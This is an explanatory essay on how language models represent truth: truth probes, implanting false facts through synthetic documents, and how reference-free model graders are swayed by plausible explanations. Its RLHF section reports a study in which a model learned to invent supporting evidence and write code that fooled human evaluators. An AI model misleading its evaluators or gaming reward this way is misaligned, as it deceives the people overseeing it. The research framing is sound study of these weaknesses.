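The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is the chance that it would write exactly that sentence. This probability falls as the sentence gets longer or uses rarer words, even if the meaning stays the same. "The train was late" is far more probable than "the train's arrival was not punctual", although both report the same event. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation do not add up to 1, because nearly all of the probability goes to other sentences.

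Probability in this sense differs from plausibility, which depends on what a sentence means. A line from a famous fairy tale is probable as text but implausible as a report of real events, while a clumsily worded remark about a late train is plausible but improbable as text. Neither property makes a sentence true, and a widespread myth can be more probable than its correction because more people have written the myth down.

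Researchers have nevertheless used such probabilities to test how well models rank claims by plausibility. An early example is *PRobELM* (Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from the edit history of Wikidata, a public database of facts. It scored ten models on whether they ranked newly added facts above less plausible alternatives. Models that were more accurate about established facts were not consistently better at this ranking.

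### Impossible and improbable events

If a model's probabilities tracked what can happen, an impossible event should always be less probable than an unusual one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends with a doctor, a patient, a guest, a medication or a stamp. It would be surprising for a guest to discover a cure, but impossible for a medication or a stamp.

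The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on 154 English pairs of each kind. Guessing would score 50%.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs with the possible sentence more probable |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor** (typical) | Stamp | 100% |
| **Doctor** (typical) | Medication | 98% |
| **Patient** (unusual, but related to the topic) | Medication | 79% |
| **Guest** (unusual and unrelated) | Stamp | 79% |
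| **Guest** (unusual and unrelated) | Medication | 31% |

On pairs like the last one, the dozens of models tested scored between 17% and 43%, all worse than guessing. "Medication" is associated with "cure" and "disease", which raised its probability more than the impossibility lowered it. Larger models did no better. Gemma 2 9B scored 17%, while the older and smaller Gemma 2B scored 40%. Michaelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mandarin. All their impossible sentences had an object doing something only a living thing can do, so the results may not extend to other kinds of impossibility.

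In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion by examining models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes for each word at each stage, or layer, of processing. They used sentences about, for example, chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they subtracted the activations for a sentence in one category from those for a sentence in the other, then averaged the differences over many pairs of sentences to get a direction in the space of activations. They compared two new sentences by measuring how far each one lay along that direction.

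They tested these directions on sentences from other sources, including the English set that Michaelov and colleagues used. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated every pair of categories at least as well as the models' probabilities did. The directions reliably distinguished unusual events from impossible ones even when the impossible sentence used a related word, a case in which the probabilities were systematically wrong. Results for smaller models were mixed.

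The directions also matched human opinion more closely than the model's probabilities did. For example, only 5% of people thought it possible that someone was about to clean a cloud. Lepori and colleagues predicted 9% from Gemma 2 9B's activations and 57% from its probabilities.

In both studies, output probabilities were a poor guide to whether an event is possible. A word's probability depends on topic, style and frequency as well as meaning, and the first three can hide information in the activations. Lepori and colleagues used labelled examples to find that information, and a model may not use everything a researcher can extract from it. But when they added the directions to the activations while a model was writing, its sentences became stranger, which is preliminary evidence that the model does use those directions.

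These results count against the view that models distinguish only more and less likely text. But an event can be possible without having happened.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a small program that uses a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Write true and false statements on one topic, such as "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is in Estonia", and label them.
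2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the final full stop. Call this list of numbers *h*.
3. Fit a classifier, which learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*. Its score for a statement is *w* · *h* + *b*, which means multiplying each activation by its weight, adding up the results and then adding *b*. A score above zero counts as "true".
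4. Test the classifier on new statements about the same topic and then on another topic, such as medicines. A probe that has only learned which cities go with which countries will fail on medicines.

In the simplest version, the weights are the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones.

A probe can pass the fourth step without detecting truth. True statements are often likelier as text than false ones, whether they concern cities or medicines, so a probe that detected likely text could do well on both topics. Researchers therefore need a control that includes false statements that are likely as text, such as "Smashing a mirror brings seven years' bad luck", and true statements that people hardly ever write, such as "Riga is not in Peru". A probe that follows likelihood will get both kinds wrong.

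To control for plausibility in *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2024) trained one probe solely to separate likely from unlikely text. It beat chance on statements about cities, where true statements were likelier than false ones, but generally did poorly where they weren't. Probes trained on true and false statements did better, so they detected something besides likely wording.

### True, false and neither

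An ordinary truth probe has no category for statements the model has no information about. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) attribute this limitation to three assumptions they consider mistaken.

- **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line.** A probe that assumes this must call every statement true or false, as if lack of support for a claim were support for its denial.
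- **Labels about the world also describe what the model knows.** "Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never met the name Bissau has no reason to treat it as false. A probe trained on such labels may learn the researchers' knowledge instead of the model's.
- **The signal is at the last word or full stop.** In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the claim is complete only at "Latvia", and the model may not carry the signal forward from there.

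One proposal sorts statements into three classes. A statement is "true" for a model if the model's knowledge gives it a probability above some threshold, "false" if its negation passes a threshold, and "neither" if both fall short. "True" here means well supported by what the model has learned, which is closer to plausibility than to truth.

To test the idea, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote roughly 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, about half of them negated. For the "neither" class, they invented names that no model could have learned about, as in the claim that the city of Staakess is in Marbate.

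The sAwMIL probe treats a sentence as a bag of words, only a few of which carry the signal. It first learns a rough boundary between bags that belong to a class and bags that don't, then trains a second classifier on the highest-scoring words in the part of the sentence that completes the claim. The researchers built one such probe for each of three classes and combined the scores into probabilities. They also used held-out examples to calibrate the probe so that it returns a set of labels that includes the right one at a chosen rate. If the set contains two labels, the prediction is uncertain.

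The new probe was tested on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified statements about invented cities and medicines as true or false, even with an added rule that allowed a "neither" label. Asking the models directly also worked poorly because they tended to favour one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, gave the label "false" too often. The new probe did better and transferred best between topics.

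Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the models use the information the probes detect. They shifted the activations along each probe's direction just before the word that completes a claim, then measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random one. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for their probe and 0.16 for the simplest two-way probe. An earlier probe that handles negation separately reached 0.41 even though it transferred poorly to new topics, so a direction can influence a model's output without reliably indicating truth.

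The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. They scored 1.93 on a measure of how many independent directions they span, where 1 means they lie on a single line and 2 means they are unrelated. Adding a third class probably explains part of this, because a probe for "true" must separate true statements from unfamiliar ones as well as false ones.

The invented names are the weakest point of the evidence for a separate "neither" signal. A model could react to Staakess only because the word wasn't in its training data. The experiment doesn't show that the probe would also detect missing knowledge when all the words are familiar, as in the claim that the railway engineer kept bees. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented statements may not capture how models represent unknown or ambiguous things, and suggest testing facts from after the training cutoff.

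### Implanting false facts

Teaching a model something false is another way to separate truth from what the model has learned. In *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this with 24 falsehoods, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each falsehood, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as fact. They then trained the model further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the falsehood in the model's instructions and editing the parameters associated with a fact.

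Training on documents worked best for implanting false claims. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature in code it wrote for a smart oven. Most of the implanted claims persisted when the researchers warned the model that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against the claims for four turns. Telling a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to think for longer and look for contradictions made almost no difference.

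How well a falsehood could be implanted in a model depended on how plausible it was beforehand. Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims into four groups and tested them with two kinds of probe. They trained the standard probe on ordinary true and false statements. For the stricter probe, which they used on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they also included other implanted claims with their correct labels, so the probe could learn what implanted falsehoods have in common.

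| Kind of falsehood | Example | Standard probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event after the training cutoff** | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly "true" | Missed all of them |
| **Event before the cutoff** | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly "true" | Missed three of five |
| **Subtle technical error** | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly "true" | Caught them |
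| **Obvious error** | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | "True" much less often | Caught them |

The standard probe also tended to label the original fact false, so the training had reversed both labels. For events after the cutoff, the model often favored the false version before any extra training. The researchers had started with surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. In the false version, no such event had happened.

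Beliefs about gravity were less stable. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. However, the four groups differ in more than plausibility. Training data contain a lot of text contradicting a false law of gravity but none contradicting a false report of an event after the cutoff, so the amount of contrary text could explain part of the pattern.

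### Truth, belief or familiarity

A probe cannot measure truth directly, because its only input is the model's activations, which depend on the model's parameters and the input text. Suppose that two worlds differ only in whether a train passed a station at 8:14 or 8:16 one day in 1931, and that no surviving text mentions it. Models trained in the same way in both worlds would have the same parameters and compute the same activations for "the train passed at 8:14". Any probe would therefore give the same output in both worlds, and an output of "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them. The implanted facts show this in practice, because the probe's reading changed while the oven temperature for cakes stayed the same.

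"Belief" describes the readings better, if it means only that a model treats a claim as settled when it answers questions and acts. For many of the implanted claims, the probe and the model's behaviour agreed. But when Slocum and colleagues merely stated a falsehood in the model's instructions, the standard probe usually labelled it true, even though the model often gave up the claim when challenged. The probe had detected what the model was going along with at that moment, which could result from either a firm belief or a temporary instruction.

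Familiarity also affects the probe's readings. Slocum and colleagues found that their stricter probe responded to features linked to "normalness" (statistically ordinary or culturally conservative text) and to hypothetical scenarios. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected some falsehoods from the tone of the documents used to teach them to the model. The researchers warn that such a difference does not show that the model disbelieves the claim.

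The evidence suggests that a good probe measures how strongly a claim is supported by a model's parametric knowledge and the text it has been given, with some interference from familiarity. Models therefore represent more than how likely a string of words is, contrary to the strongest form of the epistemia thesis. But support from what a model has learned is still plausibility relative to that model, and it matches the truth only where the training text was right. All the probing experiments used models that are small or old by late-2026 standards. Larger models may represent support more cleanly, but they would have the same limit. If the model's training text and prompt contain nothing about the engineer's life at home, even a perfect probe could report only "neither" for the claim that he kept bees.

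## How well does a model grade an answer it has no means of checking?

Suppose a user asks when a railway engineer finished a viaduct, and a model answers "1904". In reference-free grading, a second model marks that answer given the question but no reference answer, and often no encyclopedia article or search result. It is still instructed to give a verdict, such as "correct" or a mark out of five.

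The grader can then use only the text in front of it and the knowledge stored in its parameters. This is sometimes enough to redo a sum, detect that an answer contradicts itself, or reject the engineer's Nobel Prize because its parameters store who won the prize in those years. But if its training text never mentioned the viaduct, it has nothing to compare "1904" with. Like a truth probe, it would produce the same output whether the viaduct opened in 1904 or 1902. It can grade only the answer's wording, such as whether the answer sounds confident or gives reasons.

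A more capable grader will meet fewer answers that it cannot check, but on those that remain it still lacks an observation.

### Questions the grader gets wrong

To find out how much a grader's own knowledge matters, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected expert verdicts on six models' answers to 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of the questions, about business and finance, and each took about an hour to write and verify along with its reference answer. The other 40, on mathematics and reasoning, came from MT-Bench, an older benchmark with reference answers written by GPT-4. The researchers corrected 15 of those reference answers, which contained a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. Three annotators marked each of the models' 1,200 answers, and the researchers left out the 14% without a clear verdict.

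Five of the models then acted as graders. Krumdick and colleagues measured how well they agreed with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows the results when graders had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, split by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself.

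| Grader | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: expert reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| **Phi 4** | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| **Yi 1.5 34B** | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

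Without a reference answer, every grader agreed less with the experts on questions it could not answer. This was also true when graders marked one answer at a time, where GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. The questions a grader fails are probably harder, but difficulty cannot explain the whole gap, because an expert's reference answer restored most of the agreement on those questions.

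A likely explanation is that graders work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are grading. A grader whose own answer is wrong will then reject right answers and accept ones that share its mistake. Krumdick and colleagues tested something close to this by giving each grader its own earlier answer as the reference. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had answered wrong. Graders were also more likely, on average, to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves.

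The correctness of a reference mattered most. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five graders' average kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had approved, and 0.69 with a human-written answer. Subtly wrong references lowered it to 0.21, although the graders occasionally rejected them.

These graders date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models can answer many more questions. But developers write harder benchmarks as models improve, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. A grader about as capable as the models it marks will fail many of the questions that separate them, and its verdicts are least reliable on those questions.

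A rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain, can supply some of the missing knowledge. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, compared a grader's scores with an expert's. The correlation was 0.204 when the grader had only general instructions and 0.627 when it also had a rubric. Someone without financial expertise wrote the general instructions, so better ones might have narrowed the gap.

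### Hiding the source

Krumdick and colleagues varied the reference answer, while Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied whether the grader could see the material that an answer was supposed to be consistent with, such as a news article or a set of retrieved passages. They used seven public datasets and kept the grader and the rest of its instructions the same in each comparison.

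One of their tests used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people have judged whether a document supports each claim. The test measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims that a grader flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. Three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the document the three scores differed by at most 0.022.

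This test exaggerates how much a grader needs a source to judge truth. Its labels record whether a particular document supports a claim, so a grader that recognised a true claim from memory would still lose credit if the document did not support it. A grader cannot work out from general knowledge what an unseen document contains. The result applies directly to systems that must say only what their documents support, but only indirectly to judging whether a claim is true.

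Kumar and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth, a set of answers written from retrieved passages, in which people have marked the errors. One user wanted to know how much people usually pay to build a second storey onto a house. The system found three passages but replied that they gave too little information to work out a figure. A grader given only this reply found no errors in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them listed a range of $100–$300 per square foot. The reply looked like a careful abstention, and would have been one if the passages had not mentioned the cost.

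Graders without the source often flagged correct text as wrong, rather than accepting whatever sounded good. When Kumar and colleagues asked them to list errors in RAGTruth answers, they flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that contained none. With the source, they flagged 25–57%. On news summaries, a grader without the article caught 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct ones. The instructions probably contributed to the false alarms by naming the kinds of error to look for. The researchers also combined the errors flagged in three runs, which added more false alarms.

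A grader's beliefs can even make it less accurate. On short questions from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with invented ones, a grader that was given the question and the answer wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers. When it was given only the answer, it flagged 20% of them, and its balanced accuracy was 0.145 higher. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompted the grader to recall its own answer and use it as a reference. However, the instructions also differed between the two conditions. The grader may also have done well with the answer alone by judging length, since Namjoo and colleagues found that HaluEval's invented answers are much longer than its accurate ones.

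Extra material helped the grader only when it was the right material. When Kumar and colleagues gave the grader passages from a different question, it reported 20.9 nonexistent errors per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the correct ones. A reference answer helped on HaluEval, where each question has one right answer, but made grading worse on news summaries. When the grader had both the article and a good human-written summary, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618, apparently because it flagged true sentences that the human-written summary had left out.

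Kumar and colleagues derived many of their predictions from the work of W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, who argued that a regulator that responds only to errors that have already occurred can never work perfectly. The researchers wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the relevant experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the standard they had set, and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the predictions that used the theory to forecast a number failed, but the broad difference between graders with and without the source held up. The failures therefore count against the theory more than against the main measurements, which rely on other people's published labels. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet confirm when they wrote them.

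### Revising an answer on a grader's advice

Developers often have a model revise its answer using a grader's criticism. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a keyword. Two small models wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. A grader criticised each response, the original model revised it, and the program counted how many requirements the revised responses met.

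The researchers ran similar tests on HaluEval and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The table shows the results after one revision. "Missing material" means the prompt for IFEval, the background information for HaluEval, and the problem itself for GSM8K.

| Advice to the model | IFEval: requirements met | HaluEval: answers correct | GSM8K: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before any revision** | 84% | 77% | 88% |
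| **Complaints from a grader missing the material** | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| **Complaints from a grader with the material** | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| **No complaints, only an instruction to revise** | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| **The checking program's own verdict** | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, giving models complaints from a grader that had not seen the task did more harm than only telling them to revise. With the complaints, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. With only the instruction, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The grader had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and edits made for other reasons broke the other 146. In a sample of 300 responses put through repeated rounds, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

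Kumar and colleagues also ran a more realistic version, since few developers would hide the whole task from a grader. The grader saw the user's request without its specific requirements, as if those were in separate instructions that only the first model could read. The grader's complaints still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result.

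The other two datasets support a weaker conclusion. On HaluEval, the grader saw the question and lacked only the background information. Its complaints did about as much harm as an instruction to revise, so revising itself may have caused the harm. On GSM8K, the bare instruction did by far the most harm, perhaps because it led models to change correct solutions. Only the program's verdict improved on the original solutions there. A second grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, did improve all three sets when it could see the material, but made all three worse when it could not.

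### How an explanation changes the verdict

Answers often come with reasons, and a grader that cannot check an answer may judge the reasons instead. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with JUPE, a benchmark of questions about images, including medical scans and charts. A grader sees the image, the question and a proposed answer, but no reference answer, and rates the answer as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the explanations.

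The main set has 180 questions, with 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers and the explanations supporting them. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were the step-by-step reasoning that produced the answer, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. Fourteen models graded the answers.

The graders rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when no explanation was given. This fell to 29.7% with plain justifications, 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 29.9% with persuasive arguments. With one of these explanations added, graders accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. Cai and colleagues call this effect plausibility capture.

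The graders could see the image they needed to check each answer, but they got only 52% of the questions right on average when answering themselves, so many of them could not have read the image reliably. Persuasive explanations had a smaller effect on a separate set of easy questions, which the graders answered correctly 93% of the time. There, the explanations lowered the rejection rate for deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

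Graders with explanations also rejected fewer right answers. The explanations might therefore have made graders worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or simply more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of these two effects.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the grader an impression of how correct it seems. The impressions from right answers and those from wrong answers each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Right answers make a better impression on average, and the distance between the two averages is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The grader accepts an answer if its impression is above a threshold, c, which is measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A grader with a d′ of 0 cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A grader with a c of 0 is neutral, and a lower c means that it accepts more answers,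 both right and wrong.

Let W be the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative numbers. Wrong answers average d′/2 below the midpoint and right answers d′/2 above it, which gives

z(W) = c + d′/2 and z(R) = c − d′/2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and averaging the two gives c:

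d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = [z(W) + z(R)] / 2

Without explanations, the average grader rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. The corresponding z values are −0.192 and −0.729, which give a d′ of 0.54 and a c of −0.46. With plain justifications, the average grader rejected 29.7% of wrong answers and 12.6% of right ones. Those z values are −0.533 and −1.146, which give a d′ of 0.61 and a c of −0.84. The table repeats the calculation for the other explanations.

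| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| **Plain justification** | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| **Persuasive argument** | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |

The graders' bar for accepting an answer (c) dropped a lot, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) barely changed. If d′ had stayed at 0.54 and only c had moved, to −0.84, the graders would have rejected 28% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones, which is close to what they did with plain justifications. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes in both measures for each grader and then averaged them. For plain justifications, c fell by 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.50. d′ rose by 0.04, with an interval from −0.16 to +0.26, so the data are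 consistent with a small improvement, a small decline or no change.

The graders' overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because they accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice that the graders were accepting many more wrong answers.

By Bayes' rule, an explanation should raise a grader's confidence only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones to come with such an explanation. Here every answer came with one, so its presence gave no information about whether the answer was right. Its contents might still help, for instance if it described something not in the image, but most of the graders seem to have made little use of the contents.

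The graders responded to what the explanations were about. Generic filler made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. Persuasive language added nothing. Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques produced, and these ratings did not correlate with the number of wrong answers the graders accepted. A calm paragraph supporting the answer worked as well as threats or flattery.

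Two of the 14 graders resisted the explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one. Its threshold for accepting an answer rose by the same small amount whether the text was a real explanation or filler, so the support for the answer seems to have made no difference. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, and its d′ rose by 0.50 with plain justifications, which suggests that it used them to find mistakes. However, explanations misled Luna on a second set of questions, about objects in photographs. Knowing the answers well does not guarantee resistance either. Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% of the main questions correctly, more than any other grader, but plain justifications still reduced its rejection of wrong answers from 40.6% to 33.0%.

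The effect was largest in the eight open models, at about 20 percentage points. Cai and colleagues ran every commercial model at its lowest reasoning setting, so more reasoning might help some of them. But explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked graders to reason before giving a verdict.

### True reasons that do not help

Graders can also approve an explanation because they are answering too easy a question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) examines how language models explain decisions that follow fixed rules, such as who can have public housing. In one example, a family has assets over the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it under US rules. A model explained that the family's assets were over the limit, which was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be turned down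 because of the home.

Arunkumar calls an explanation valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision. Because the rules are exact, a program can check this once another model has listed those facts. Arunkumar collected explanations from 20 models and gave each of three graders 2,800 of them, all for denials with more than one reason. The graders saw the details of the case and rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

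When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the graders gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings barely separated valid explanations from invalid ones. Arunkumar measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5, and the three graders scored between 0.56 and 0.62.

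Most of the explanations did name a true reason, so high marks for correctness were often deserved. But the ratings were poor at picking out the explanations that did not, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56. When Arunkumar instead asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. The two stronger graders therefore had the information and ability to find the useless explanations, but did not use them when asked about correctness.

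### What training on such verdicts rewards

Verdicts matter more when developers use them to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. If the score comes from an evaluator that cannot check the answers, training rewards any answer the evaluator accepts, including wrong ones.

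The average rates from JUPE show how large this reward could be. Suppose a model earns one point whenever a grader accepts its answer. Without an explanation, a wrong answer would earn 0.576 points on average and a right one 0.767. Adding a plain justification to the wrong answer would raise its score to 0.703. The model would therefore gain 0.191 points by correcting its answer and 0.127, about two-thirds as much, by justifying the wrong one. It would still score highest by being right and giving reasons, but on a question it cannot answer, it could gain points by giving a convincing justification. Cai and colleagues did not train any models, so this is only an illustration.

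An earlier experiment did train models, with people as the evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer's correctness, people's ratings of it and the reward model's score can all differ, and only the score directly affects the language model's training.

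In the main task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, with two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide within three minutes which answer was right. These evaluators could read the passage but had little time to search it. Other people had already established the correct answers without a time limit.

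Training made the model's answers more popular but hardly any more accurate. The table shows how the people's judgments changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward model | Answers approved | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings of arguments** | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
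| **General preferences** | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |

With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Wen and colleagues concluded from the evaluators' comments that the model, which had not been told to mislead anyone, had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

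A second task, writing computer programs, gave a similar result. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. In a pilot study, the evaluators had mostly written a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The false positive rate rose by 18.3 points. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and some of the faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

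Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe. The probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on the errors that arose from ordinary training.

These models were small and are now old, and three minutes is a short time to check an argument about a long text. The experiment shows that ordinary feedback can make errors more convincing, but not how often this happens in current models. Later studies have found related weaknesses in automated graders, which many developers now use in place of people. The JUPE results show that most of the graders tested would reward a supporting explanation whether or not the answer is right. Kumar and colleagues compare the growing damage in their revision experiment to training against an imperfect reward model,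 though the harm in their case came from false criticism of good work. A grader that cannot check answers may thus train a model to defend its mistakes or to abandon correct answers, depending on whether the grader tends to accept too much or criticize too much.

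## What happens when a grader's prior knowledge contradicts the evidence it is given?

A reference answer usually makes a grader more accurate, but it can contradict what the grader learned in training. Suppose a benchmark asks when a railway viaduct was finished, and the reference answer is 1902, but the grader's training text gave 1904. If a model answers "1902", the grader can mark it right because it matches the reference, or wrong because it contradicts the training text.

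### Swapped reference answers

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts deliberately. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets (NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, which covers science) and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. They then replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one, mainly in two ways:

- **Random swap:** They used another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, "Joyce John II", who was not a footballer, replaced Gianluigi Buffon.
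- **Plausible swap:** GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

GPT-4o wrote answers to match the references. Pairing each answer with each reference gave four cases:

| | Answer names Buffon | Answer names Lehmann |
|---|---|---|
| **Original reference: Buffon** | Should accept | Should reject |
| **Swapped reference: Lehmann** | Should reject | Should accept |

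Thirteen models graded the answers (three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen). They followed SimpleQA's instructions to compare each answer with a "gold target", so a grader could get all four cases right without knowing anything about football.

The table shows results for random swaps on SciQ. The last two columns cover only the swapped references.

| Grader | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | False answers accepted (they match the reference) | True answers accepted (they contradict it) |
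|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| **Qwen-3-4B-think** | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| **Qwen-2.5-72B** | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that graders disregard the reference and rely on parametric knowledge, but this describes only some of the errors. A grader that completely ignored the reference would accept every true answer and reject every false one, so it would score 0% with swapped references. GPT-4o rejected about 86% of both true and false answers, as if an answer had to be true and match the reference. Qwen-3-4B-think, a small reasoning model, accepted most of both, as if meeting either condition were enough.

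Plausible swaps did less damage than random ones, perhaps because random swaps are more obviously wrong. On SciQ, GPT-4o lost 22.0 percentage points with plausible swaps and 48.7 with random ones.

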